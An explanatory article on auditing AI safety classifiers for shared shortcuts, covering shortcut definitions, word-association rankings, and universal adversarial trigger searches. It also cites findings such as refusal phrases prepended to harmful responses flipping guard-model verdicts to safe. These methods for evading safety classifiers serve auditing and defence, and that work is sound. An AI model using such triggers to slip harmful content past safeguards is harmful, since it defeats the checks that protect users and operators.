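# Auditing text safety classifiers for shared shortcuts with adversarial inputs

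## Safety classifiers and why shared errors matter

A safety classifier, or guard model, labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use one to check the user's message before the chatbot gets it, the chatbot's answer before the user gets it, or both. If the classifier labels a text unsafe, the surrounding software may block the text, pass it to a slower and better model, or simply log it. Researchers also run these classifiers offline to count how often a chatbot gives harmful answers.

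All safety classifiers make mistakes, and the audits described here look for mistakes with a common cause. Sometimes the cause is a shortcut, which is roughly a word or stock phrase that appeared with one label in the training data and that the classifier has come to depend on. Anyone who adds that phrase to other texts may cause the classifier to give those texts the same wrong label. An auditor edits inputs to look for such features, then tries to establish that the feature, and nothing else about the edit, changed the label.

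### What a classifier receives and returns

A safety classifier's input is either a prompt alone or a prompt and its response. Some responses look harmless without the prompt, so Anthropic's researchers moved to an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the two together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that human testers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt as in the earlier system, which judged prompts and responses separately.

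Some classifiers return more than a single word. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, returns a safety label (safe, unsafe or controversial), a category of harm and, for responses, whether the chatbot refused. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), the model writes these out as text and a small program extracts them by pattern matching. Whoever runs the classifier has to decide how to treat "controversial" cases. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode, which counts them as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe.

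Behind the label there is usually a number. In the classifiers that Kezins, Ekka and colleagues built for *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), the network turns a text x into a list of numbers h(x), and a last layer computes

s(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b),

where training has set the weights w and the constant b, and σ squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1. The classifier labels the text unsafe when the score s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. Other systems use more than one cut-off. The classifier in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) refuses a prompt when the unsafe score reaches 0.43, sends it for review when the model is unsure between labels, and allows the rest; for operators who want to catch more, there is a setting with the threshold at 0.35.

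Scores matter to an auditor because they can show effects that don't change the label. With a threshold of 0.5, altering the input can lower the score from 0.95 to 0.55 and leave the label the same.

Three kinds of model classify text for safety in 2026. The smallest are encoders, which have perhaps a few hundred million parameters and process the whole text in one pass to output a score. The second kind are language models, mostly of one to twelve billion parameters, fine-tuned to generate a safety label as text, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, Allen AI's WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. Some people also use a general model such as Claude as a judge, with written instructions on what counts as harmful.

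Cost is a major factor in choosing a guard. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) identifies serving cost as the main limitation of guards that write out their verdict. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) measured a median of 3.6 milliseconds for a 150-million-parameter encoder and 718 milliseconds for Llama Guard 4 on the same machine, with both processing conversations in batches of eight. The gap depends heavily on the setup, since *RealGuard* (2026) lists 62 milliseconds for the same Llama Guard model.

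Operators also combine different kinds of classifiers. In the system of Cunningham and colleagues, a classifier that uses very little compute screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a second one that uses more. The second classifier never receives the exchanges that the first one clears, so it can't correct an error that many of them share.

### Two kinds of error and what they cost

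A false negative is a harmful input that the classifier labels safe, and a false positive is a harmless input that it labels unsafe. The false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier labels safe, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it labels unsafe. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful.

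Lowering a classifier's threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Kezins and colleagues tested a small classifier on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. At a threshold of 0.48, it missed 14 of the harmful texts and raised 6 false alarms (the counts follow from the precision and recall they report). They then lowered the threshold to 0.13 so that the classifier caught every harmful text in the test set, and false alarms rose to 59.

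The harm from a missed response depends on its content, and working instructions for a weapon can do far more harm than an insult. Jeon and colleagues treat missing a harmful response as the more serious error, so they report its rate separately. The classifiers they compared differed widely in how they balanced misses against false alarms. On 42,899 test conversations, a Claude-based judge missed 0.6% of the harmful cases, but only 19% of what it flagged carried a harmful label (its precision). Llama Guard 4 missed 65.8%, with a precision of 44%. These rates need some caution because the labels came with the original prompts and nobody relabelled the responses. A classifier that correctly passes a polite refusal of a harmful prompt could therefore be counted as missing a harmful case.

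*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) points out that a classifier with a fixed false-positive rate wrongly blocks more ordinary users as harmless traffic grows. An earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38% of production traffic, or 3,800 exchanges per million. Cunningham and colleagues write that this rate and the computation the system required limited its use. Their own system flagged 0.05%, or 500 per million.

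A false positive rate is also hard to interpret without knowing which harmless texts were used to measure it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) separates false alarms on everyday requests from false alarms on requests that are close to a harmful topic and differ from it only in intent. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), ShieldGemma's threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. It caught 80 to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless ones were ordinary instructions, but 15 to 31% when they came from XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

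An average false alarm rate can hide differences between types of prompts. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports a detector that wrongly flags fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts, averaged over seven test sets. It wrongly flagged none of the programming or school mathematics prompts, but 3 to 6% of those in Alpaca, depending on the underlying model. Alpaca is a set of general instructions and probably the closest of the seven to what people type into a chatbot.

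### Two classifiers with the same score

In an invented example, two classifiers label the same 1,000 harmful inputs, and each misses 100. The first classifier, Scattered, misses inputs for unrelated reasons, such as an odd spelling, a rare topic or a very long text. The second, Shared, misses exactly the 100 inputs that contain a certain phrase, and it misses them because of that phrase.

Both have a false negative rate of 10%. If they also raise equally many false alarms, then accuracy, precision and every other figure computed from the counts of right and wrong labels will agree. Such a figure adds up errors and throws away what the errors have in common. One can write this out. Let p be the share of harmful inputs that contain the phrase, m₁ the miss rate among those inputs and m₀ the miss rate among the others. Then

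false negative rate = p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀.

Here p is 0.1. For Scattered, m₁ and m₀ are both about 0.1, since the phrase makes no difference. For Shared, m₁ is 1 and m₀ is 0. The sum is 0.1 in both cases, so the sum alone doesn't determine m₁ and m₀.

Suppose we now insert the phrase into the 900 inputs that each classifier caught. Scattered changes its label to safe on 9 of them, because any insertion disturbs a few borderline cases, and Shared does so on 720. Scattered now misses 109 of the 1,000 inputs and Shared misses 820. Shared still catches 180, presumably because the rest of the text is so plainly harmful that the phrase does not outweigh it. Inserting the phrase sets p to 1 in the formula. An attacker who has learned the phrase can do the same by using it every time, even though it was rare in the test set.

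The average is a poor guide because the phrase is rare. If only 2 of the 1,000 test inputs had contained it, failing on both would have lowered Shared's average by 0.2 percentage points, too small a drop for anyone to investigate.

If the 100 missed inputs all concerned one unfamiliar topic, and people who write about that topic tended to use the phrase, the phrase would be common among the misses without causing them. Inserting it into other inputs would then barely change the classifiers' outputs. Insertion can therefore often show whether the phrase causes the misses, which can't be determined by sorting them by phrase.

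Real classifiers show the same pattern. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added a short refusal to the start of harmful responses and left the rest of each response unchanged. Before the change, WildGuard and a guard model from NVIDIA had similar F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 75.9 and 73.4. At least one of three refusal phrases changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to unharmful on 37.7% of the 282 harmful responses in the test, compared with 4.9% for the NVIDIA model. Among only the responses that each model had originally classified as harmful, the figures are roughly 56% and 8%.

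Other evidence suggests that such dependence is common. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that guard models often rely on particular keywords and perform much worse when the keywords are distributed differently. *The Illusion of Intent* describes simple detectors, working from a language model's internal activity, that ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one (an AUROC of 1.0, where 0.5 is chance). Removing the telltale words lowered the AUROC to below 0.10. A detector that had only lost its information should score near 0.5. Below 0.10 the ranking is almost reversed, so removing the words must have done more than take away a clue.

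*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that average accuracy can be high while performance on some subgroups is unacceptably poor. The usual remedy is to measure accuracy on subgroups. But this requires knowing the subgroups first, and in Shared's case nobody has yet thought of inputs containing this phrase as a group.

Adding more models does not necessarily help either. Jeon and colleagues trained their encoders on the majority vote of seven judges. Voting removes a mistake that only one judge makes, but if most of the judges make the same mistake, it stays in the training labels and an encoder can learn it as if it were correct.

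### The steps of an audit

The order below is a logical one. In practice auditors go back and forth, and some check the correct labels before they measure anything.

1. Propose or search for a change. The auditor may suspect something and write a cue, a readable word or phrase that tests the suspicion. Or a program may search for a universal trigger, one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that works on many inputs and need not make sense to a reader.
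2. Apply the same change to many varied inputs, without tailoring it to any of them.
3. Measure how many inputs move to the target label, the label towards which the auditor is trying to push them. The share that changes to it is the flip rate, and the figure is meaningless without its denominator. The 720 flips above are 80% of the inputs that Shared had caught and 72% of all harmful inputs. When a large share of varied inputs lands on one label, the result is a collapse.
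4. Check that the correct labels have stayed the same. If an insertion turns a harmful request into a harmless one, a classifier that changes its label is doing its job.
5. Compare with control insertions, pieces of text of similar length in the same place that lack the suspected feature. Feng and colleagues used three sentences that express no refusal, and at least one of them flipped 0.7% of the harmful responses for WildGuard. For the NVIDIA model the controls flipped 3.6%, nearly as many as the refusals did, so most of its small effect may have little to do with refusal.
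6. Repeat the measurement on held-out inputs, which played no part in finding or choosing the change. A search that tries thousands of candidates will turn up a few that happen to suit the inputs it searched on.
7. Look for the cause, in the training data or inside the model.

If the effect remains after these checks, the auditor has good reason to say that the classifier has a systematic blind spot. This is a class of inputs that the classifier mislabels for the same reason, so the error recurs on new inputs of that class.

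*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates a version of this procedure for ordinary text classifiers. One of its tasks is natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A language model proposes surface patterns from the training texts without seeing the labels, and writes each pattern as a small program that returns true or false. A statistical test then checks whether the pattern is associated with a label, first on one part of the data and again on another. The next test checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often on examples where the pattern is present but the label is wrong than on examples where the pattern is absent. For the patterns that pass, another language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and the researchers measure how far the predicted probability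 of the associated label drops.

The later steps are needed because an audit that stops at statistical associations can report shortcuts that models do not use. In the inference data, the word "never" is associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86, but that does not show whether a model trained on the data relies on the word. Of ten patterns that had passed the statistical tests, Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed that BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both models had learned from the same examples. They confirmed none on sentiment classification.

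### How an audit differs from a benchmark and from red-teaming

A benchmark score estimates how often a classifier is right on a fixed collection of inputs, so it can show that something is wrong without showing what. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard scored highest overall at 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on prompts from public collections and only 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study. One possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the public prompts had leaked into training. The drop does not show whether the newly missed prompts have anything in common that a small repair could fix. Young also marked the prompts that at least seven of the ten models got wrong, which identifies the hard cases but not their cause.

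Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to get harmful text past a system, usually lets the tester change each input in a different way. A tester might get 100 harmful prompts past a classifier by rewriting them in 100 different ways. That would prove the classifier fragile, and a developer could add all 100 to the training data, but there would be no reason to expect the classifier to miss the next prompt for any of the same reasons. An auditor looking for a shared shortcut has to make the same change to every input. Such a change is harder to find, but the developer learns much more from it.

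Because of this restriction, a classifier like Scattered would pass such an audit and still miss one harmful input in ten. A clean result also does not rule out other shared errors. Kezins and colleagues object that red-teaming can only rule out the attacks someone tried, and this objection applies equally to an auditor's list of cues.

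## What counts as a shortcut

A word is a shortcut if it is correlated with a label in the training data (correlation), its presence does not determine the correct label (insufficiency), and the trained classifier depends on it anyway (reliance). Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Correlation is by far the easiest to establish, so auditors may be tempted to check only that.

### Correlation, insufficiency and reliance

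Let Y be the label of a text and A some feature of it, such as whether it contains a given word. The feature and the label are correlated if, for some values a and y,

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y).

The inequality means that label y is more or less common among texts with the feature than in the whole collection. Ravuru and Srivastava use it to define a spurious correlation.

The inequality also covers features that a classifier should use. For example, nearly every text that contains working instructions for making a nerve agent is harmful, so that feature satisfies the inequality even though it isn't a shortcut. To decide whether a correlated feature is insufficient for the label, an auditor also needs to know something about what the label means, which can't be learned from the counts.

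The inequality doesn't imply reliance either, because it describes only texts and labels, not the classifier. Two models trained on the same data can differ in reliance, as BERT and RoBERTa did. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, treats a spurious correlation as a property of the data that becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it.

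In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. It had learned to classify by position, which has no bearing on whether something is a star. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller, and so would recognizing the shapes. A test set with the same layout therefore can't be used to determine which rule the network learned. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data from a different distribution.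 An auditor who inserts a word into texts where it rarely occurs is creating a small dataset of the second kind.

A classifier can also rely on a shortcut when no single word is correlated with the label. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a toy training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so checking the words one at a time would reveal no correlation. A classifier can still get all four phrases right by memorising the pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good".

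### Ranking words by correlation

An auditor who has the training data can rank words by how strongly they go with a label, and use the top of the list as candidates for testing. A common measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, y) = log₂ [ P(a, y) / (P(a) · P(y)) ] = log₂ [ P(y | a) / P(y) ].

It is zero when the word makes no difference to the probability of the label, and 1 bit when the word doubles it. Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies PMI by how often the word and the label occur together:

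LMI(a, y) = P(a, y) · PMI(a, y).

Suppose half of 10,000 texts are harmful. Word A occurs in 20 texts, all harmful. Word B occurs in 2,000, of which 1,600 are harmful.

| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its texts that are harmful | 20 / 20 = 1.00 | 1,600 / 2,000 = 0.80 |
| PMI | log₂(1.00 / 0.50) = 1.00 | log₂(0.80 / 0.50) = 0.68 |
| LMI | 0.002 × 1.00 = 0.002 | 0.16 × 0.68 = 0.108 |

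A ranks first by PMI and B by LMI. If A had occurred in just one harmful text, its PMI would still be 1.00, which is the main weakness of PMI as a guide to what a classifier might have learned.

Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, compared the two rankings on a language model for legal text that they had fine-tuned to detect unfair clauses in terms of service. Inserting the eight words with the highest LMI for the label "fair" into unfair clauses lowered accuracy from 80% to around 60%. Inserting the eight words with the highest PMI lowered it only to around 76%. About nine in ten clauses in their data are fair, and any word that occurs only in fair clauses, even once, ties for the highest PMI. I wouldn't generalise far from one classifier and one set of eight words per ranking, but I would expect this result if a model needs many examples to learn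 a shortcut.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replace both rankings with a significance test. If a word occurs n times, a share p̂ of those occurrences carry the label, and p₀ is the share to expect from a word that carries no information, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

This gives 4.5 for A and 26.8 for B. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words of an inference dataset with a strict correction for the number of tests, which would put the threshold here at about 5.0. A would narrowly miss it. If a word unrelated to harm appeared in 20 texts, all 20 would be harmful about once in a million tries, which is not quite rare enough when testing 28,000 words.

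The test also picks out very common words that are only mildly associated with a label, such as "for" and "to", which a PMI ranking would miss. To see whether models use such words, Gardner and colleagues gave a trained model single-word inputs. For the label "entailment", the predicted probability was on average 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z than for the 50 with the lowest. The difference was 12.5 points for "contradiction" and 7.9 for "neutral". They caution that a model may treat a word differently inside a real sentence, so this is weaker evidence of reliance than inserting the words into ordinary texts would provide.

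### Whether every predictive word is spurious

Researchers often call an unwanted correlation "spurious", but they disagree about what the word means. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position, arguing that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. For example, "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature changes the odds of any label.

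On this view, correlations get into a dataset through the way people collect it. Gardner and colleagues model this by supposing that a collector discards a text with probability r whenever it combines a certain word with the "wrong" label. If texts containing the word were initially split evenly between the two labels, the favoured label's share of them becomes 1 / (2 − r). At r = 0.75 the share is 0.8, the figure for word B above. Collecting more texts in the same way doesn't change the share, but it makes the correlation more statistically significant.

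One objection is that almost every word imperfectly predicts something, so a definition this wide doesn't separate harmful correlations from harmless ones. Eisenstein (2022) makes this objection precise in *Informativeness and Invariance*, using an artificial grammar that generates short restaurant reviews. Suppose that 80% of the reviews about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative. "Pizza" then predicts a positive label, as does "delicious". Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a given review doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" reverses it. Both words fail Gardner and colleagues' criterion, but only the correlation with "pizza" is likely to break when the reviewers change.

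Eisenstein also shows the converse, that a word can affect the correct label without being informative. If writers use negation in exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the label on its own, but changing either one still flips the sentiment. So neither property implies the other. Even in this tiny grammar, all the words are uninformative only when several probabilities balance exactly. Eisenstein concludes that a useful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the task.

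Gardner and colleagues' partial answer is that what counts as a shortcut depends on the goal. They accept that a system built to classify reviews accurately should exploit the word "amazing", and object only to treating this as evidence that a machine understands language. A safety classifier is also built to classify accurately, so it seems that it should exploit such correlations too. But some people who write to chatbots choose their words to fool a guard model, which film reviewers don't do with a sentiment classifier. A correlation that these people can break whenever they like is much less useful than its strength in the training data suggests.

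Removing every such correlation from the data isn't realistic. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that after balancing single words, one would have to balance pairs, then triples, and that balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn from. They also think some of these correlations are worth keeping. Readers rely on default meanings when they have little context, such as assuming that someone who receives a gift is happy, and a model without defaults would have little basis for interpreting a short text.

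### Necessary and sufficient features

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) sorts features in a way that is more useful to an auditor, based on what would happen to the correct label if someone changed the feature and left the rest of the text alone.

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if one replaced the feature, in texts that have both the feature and the label.
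- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in texts that have neither.

A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so it is irrelevant to the sentiment. In the inference task, the word "not" is often necessary for a contradiction. For example, "the differential will not grow" contradicts a statement that the differential adds up over time, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. However, "not" isn't sufficient, because adding it to an arbitrary sentence pair doesn't reliably create a contradiction.

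Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that this may make every feature spurious to some degree, since context can modify almost anything, and suggest accepting features with high sufficiency in practice. The objection to Gardner and colleagues' definition therefore still applies, but it is less damaging because Joshi and colleagues' definition separates irrelevant features from necessary ones, and the two need different tests.

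An auditor can test whether a classifier relies on an irrelevant feature by changing the feature and checking whether the prediction changes. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this an invariance test, and distinguishes it from a sensitivity test, which makes the smallest edit that should flip the correct label. If the feature is necessary, changing it may also change the correct label, so the auditor has to keep it fixed and vary the context, which introduces other differences. Joshi and colleagues had this problem when testing whether models conclude that one sentence follows from another because the two share words. On overlapping pairs where the second sentence does not follow, RoBERTa was right 56.2% of the time in one test set and 93.6% in another. The harder set used constructions that were rare in training, so some of its errors may come from unfamiliar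 grammar instead of overlap.

The distinction also affects whether a feature can be removed without hurting accuracy. Joshi and colleagues planted an irrelevant feature, a double exclamation mark, in natural language inference data and later erased it from the model's internal representation with little loss of accuracy. Erasing word overlap in the same way caused a large drop, because the model needs information about which words two sentences share.

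The probability of sufficiency can serve as a baseline for a safety classifier's flip rate. In the invented example of the classifier called Shared, the phrase made none of the harmful texts harmless, so its probability of sufficiency for the correct label "safe" was zero. But the phrase led the classifier to switch its label to "safe" for 80% of the harmful texts it had caught. The gap between zero and 80% is the evidence of a shortcut.

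### Who decides what is relevant

Calling a feature a shortcut assumes that someone knows what the correct label depends on. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined how 287 papers justify calling a correlation spurious. Only 4% used the definition from statistics, a correlation without a causal link. More common criteria were whether the correlation holds on new data (44%), whether the feature is relevant to the task (36%), whether using it does harm (28%), and whether a person would use it (18%). A paper could count under several criteria. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness mostly reflects what developers want from a model and is rarely a property of the data.

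Surveys of the field disagree as well. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) requires a spurious attribute to be non-predictive of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, and defines spuriousness by relevance to the task. In its example, a model sorts pictures into landbirds and waterbirds. The background is spurious if the task is to classify birds by their bodies, but relevant if the task is to classify them by habitat.

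The second view suits safety classifiers better, since their training data can contain a phrase that always appears with one label but has nothing to do with harm. What counts as relevant then depends on the operator's written policy, and two operators can reasonably disagree about the same word.

### Hard cases

A feature can be irrelevant to the correct label, relevant but not enough to determine it, or part of the concept, meaning that under the policy its presence decides the label. The examples below are invented unless a source is named.

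If the policy for a children's app forbids slurs in any context, a slur is part of the concept, and a classifier that reacts to the word alone is doing what the operator asked. Under a policy against demeaning people, the slur is relevant but insufficient, because a historian or someone reporting abuse to a moderator may quote it. An auditor who doesn't know which policy applies can't say whether flagging those texts is an error.

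**Identity terms.** Bell and Wang note that minority groups are frequent targets of online abuse, so the correlation between mentions of them and toxicity is stable and may hold on new data. The correlation can therefore pass a test based on generalisation, but it gives no reason to flag someone who mentions being gay. Bell and Wang cite research from 2021 in which toxicity detectors often rated such neutral terms as highly toxic. Identity terms are sometimes relevant, though. Replacing the group with wasps turns a call to exterminate people into a remark about pest control. Swapping one group's name for another's is therefore safer than deleting the name, since under most policies the swap doesn't change the correct label.

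If a prompt tells a chatbot to ignore its operator's instructions, changing "ignore" to "follow" can remove the attack. In "ignore the typos in my draft", the word is harmless. For a classifier that detects attempts to override instructions, "ignore" is therefore relevant but insufficient, because the correct label also depends on what the user wants ignored. The word is irrelevant to a classifier that detects only requests about weapons.

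**A refusal phrase before harmful text.** Feng and colleagues distinguish whether a chatbot refused from whether its response is harmful, two questions a guard model may have to answer. A refusal phrase is good evidence that the chatbot refused, but it does not determine whether the response is harmful, because a response can open with a refusal and then give dangerous instructions in full. The phrase is irrelevant to the harm label when the instructions remain just as usable, even though refusals and harmless labels almost always occur together in the training data that Feng and colleagues examined.

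A safety disclaimer can be a shortcut only where it is irrelevant to whether the text is harmful. A warning to wear gloves doesn't make instructions for a nerve agent any safer to publish. But a warning about liver damage may make an answer about the maximum dose of a painkiller acceptable, and a classifier should take it into account. To test disclaimers as a shortcut, an auditor therefore needs texts that are harmful with or without one. One of Feng and colleagues' control sentences, a remark that the topic involves safety considerations, comes close to such a test. The controls together barely affected WildGuard, so this remark can't have had much effect either. A longer disclaimer, or one that claims a legitimate purpose, might have more.

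## Searching for one change that moves many inputs to one label

An auditor who suspects a particular phrase can insert it into many texts and count how many labels change. An auditor with no phrase in mind can have a program search for a trigger. The program needs a number to minimise, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) set out one that several later studies adopted.

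### The objective

Suppose the auditor wants to push inputs x towards a target label ỹ by putting a trigger t in front of them. Write f(t; x) for the classifier's output on the combined text. The loss L(ỹ, f(t; x)) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to ỹ, so it is near zero when the classifier is confident of the target label. A universal trigger is the one with the lowest average loss over a collection of inputs D:

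t* = argmin_t E_{x ∼ D} [ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ].

To look for missed harm, D would consist of harmful texts and ỹ would be "safe".

The trigger t* is universal because it minimises the average loss over inputs. Minimising the loss separately for each x would give every input its own trigger. These triggers can't do worse on average, since each could be t*, and they usually do better. But, as with red-teaming, each may succeed for a different reason.

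This search is targeted, meaning that it tries to move every input to one chosen label. An untargeted search maximises the loss on the correct label, so any wrong label counts as a success. When the inputs have different correct labels, an untargeted search can succeed without moving them all to one label. Suppose a classifier labels 500 harmful and 500 harmless texts perfectly, and a trigger then makes it mislabel half of each group. Accuracy falls to 50%, but the classifier still labels 500 texts safe and 500 unsafe. If all the inputs have the same correct label and there are only two labels, both searches push the inputs towards the other label.

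The loss only approximates the flip rate. Suppose trigger A gives the target label a probability of 0.6 on each of two inputs, and trigger B gives it 0.99 on one and 0.4 on the other. With a threshold of 0.5, A flips both inputs and B flips one, but the search would choose B because its average loss is lower (0.46 against 0.51). Programs minimise the loss anyway because it changes smoothly, whereas the number of flips doesn't change until an input crosses the threshold.

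### When a classifier adds up its evidence

The simplest case is a classifier that counts words, multiplies each count by a weight and adds the results:

s(x) = b + Σⱼ wⱼ · cⱼ(x),

where cⱼ(x) is the number of times word j occurs in x. It labels a text unsafe when the score is above 0. Take five unsafe texts and add one word with a weight of −3 to each.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Text 5 |
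|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe score before | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Unsafe score after | −2.5 | −1.8 | −1.0 | −0.2 | 1.1 |

Four of the five texts flip to safe. The word subtracts 3 from the score whatever else is in the text, so the texts can be about entirely different things. Any classifier that adds up evidence in this way will give most texts the same label when someone adds a word that shifts the score by more than most texts' distance from the threshold. The auditor doesn't need to search for the best trigger here, and can just look up the word with the lowest weight and repeat it as often as the length allows. Two copies of this word would flip all five texts.

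A word can cause this collapse without being a shortcut. If the same classifier scored film reviews, with positive reviews above 0, the word might be "dreadful", which should have a large negative weight. The number of flips also depends on how many copies are inserted and on the texts' original scores. Inserting 42 copies of a nearly neutral word, with a weight of −0.1, would flip all five texts. If the five scores had all been between 0.1 and 0.5, one copy of a word with a weight of −0.6 would have flipped them all.

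In a neural network, the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so there is no list of word weights to read off, but a single change can still mislead the network on many inputs. Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, added one small vector to the internal representation of every token that BERT received. Accuracy on sentiment was 92.9% without any change, 93.1% with a random vector, and 58.5% with a vector of the same size that they had optimised on training texts. Nobody can type such a vector into a chatbot, so it is not yet a trigger, but the result suggests that many inputs are vulnerable in a shared direction and that random changes are unlikely to find it.

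### Gradient-guided token replacement

Text makes the search harder because one can't change a word by a small amount. Wallace and colleagues adapted HotFlip, an earlier method that uses the gradient to guess which replacement words are worth trying. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as one alters a token's embedding, the numbers that represent it inside the network.

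1. Choose a trigger length and fill the trigger with an ordinary word, such as "the the the". Put it in front of every text in a batch, for instance a batch of positive film reviews.
2. Compute the loss for the target label, here "negative", and its gradient gᵢ with respect to the embedding eᵢ of each trigger token, averaged over the batch.
3. For every token in the vocabulary, with embedding e′, estimate how the loss would change if that token replaced the current one. The first-order estimate is (e′ − eᵢ)ᵀ gᵢ.
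4. Take the candidates with the lowest estimates, run the classifier on the batch with each of them in place, and keep the one with the lowest actual loss.
5. Go on to the next position, then to another batch, until the trigger stops improving.

The third step takes little compute because it needs only one dot product of two short vectors per token. For the models in the study, ranking the whole vocabulary took less compute than running the classifier once. But the estimate is crude because it assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate from one word to another.

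A toy example with two-number embeddings shows why the fourth step is needed. Suppose the current word is at (0, 0), the batch loss is 2.0 and the gradient is (0.8, −0.5). The estimated loss is 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2 for a word at (−1, 0) and 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 for a word at (0, 1). If running the classifier gives actual losses of 1.7 and 1.3, the search keeps the second word, even though the first had the lower estimate. Wallace and colleagues report that trying several candidates greatly improved their results on a sentiment model. Restarting from different random words led to triggers with similar losses, so the trigger a search returns is probably one of many, and its exact wording deserves little weight.

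"Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP" tested this kind of search on a sentiment classifier, after removing sentiment words from the vocabulary so that the search couldn't simply return "amazing". The search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed in front of them. For negative reviews, it found "comedy comedy blutarsky", which lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers had a larger effect, with accuracy on positive reviews at 46% for one word and 13% for ten.

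In natural language inference, a larger share of predictions moved to one label. Wallace and colleagues searched for a single word to add before the second sentence of each pair, and recorded how the predictions changed. They found the words on the development set and measured their effect on the test set. The figures below, in percent, are for one of their models.

| Correct label | Added word | Predicted entailment | Predicted neutral | Predicted contradiction |
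|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.46 | 8.58 | 1.96 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.15 | 0.42 | 99.43 |
| Entailment | championship | 0.06 | 98.40 | 1.54 |
| Contradiction | none | 5.10 | 10.10 | 84.80 |
| Contradiction | inspiring | 2.87 | 31.3 | 65.83 |

"Nobody" and "championship" both wiped out accuracy on the entailment pairs, but they moved the pairs to different labels. Contradiction pairs were much harder to move, and those that moved went to neutral. None of the five words that worked best on them raised the share of entailment predictions.

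Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't be tailored to increase the overlap in each pair, so it can't exploit this shortcut. Joshi and colleagues tested overlap directly, and their results give this explanation some support. An auditor's search over insertions can therefore fail even when the classifier relies heavily on a shortcut, if no single insertion can create the feature that the shortcut depends on.

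### Searches that need no gradients

Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals. An auditor who has the training data can instead use pointwise mutual information (PMI) or local mutual information (LMI) to rank words by their association with the target label, then insert the top-ranked words into the inputs.

On the inference data, choosing words by PMI worked almost as well as the search. The words "no", "tv" and "naked" have some of the highest PMI values for contradiction. Inserting them one at a time lowered the model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.46% to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77%. Unlike "no", "tv" has nothing to do with contradiction. It presumably ranks high because the people who wrote the contradictions often had someone watching television instead of doing what the first sentence described.

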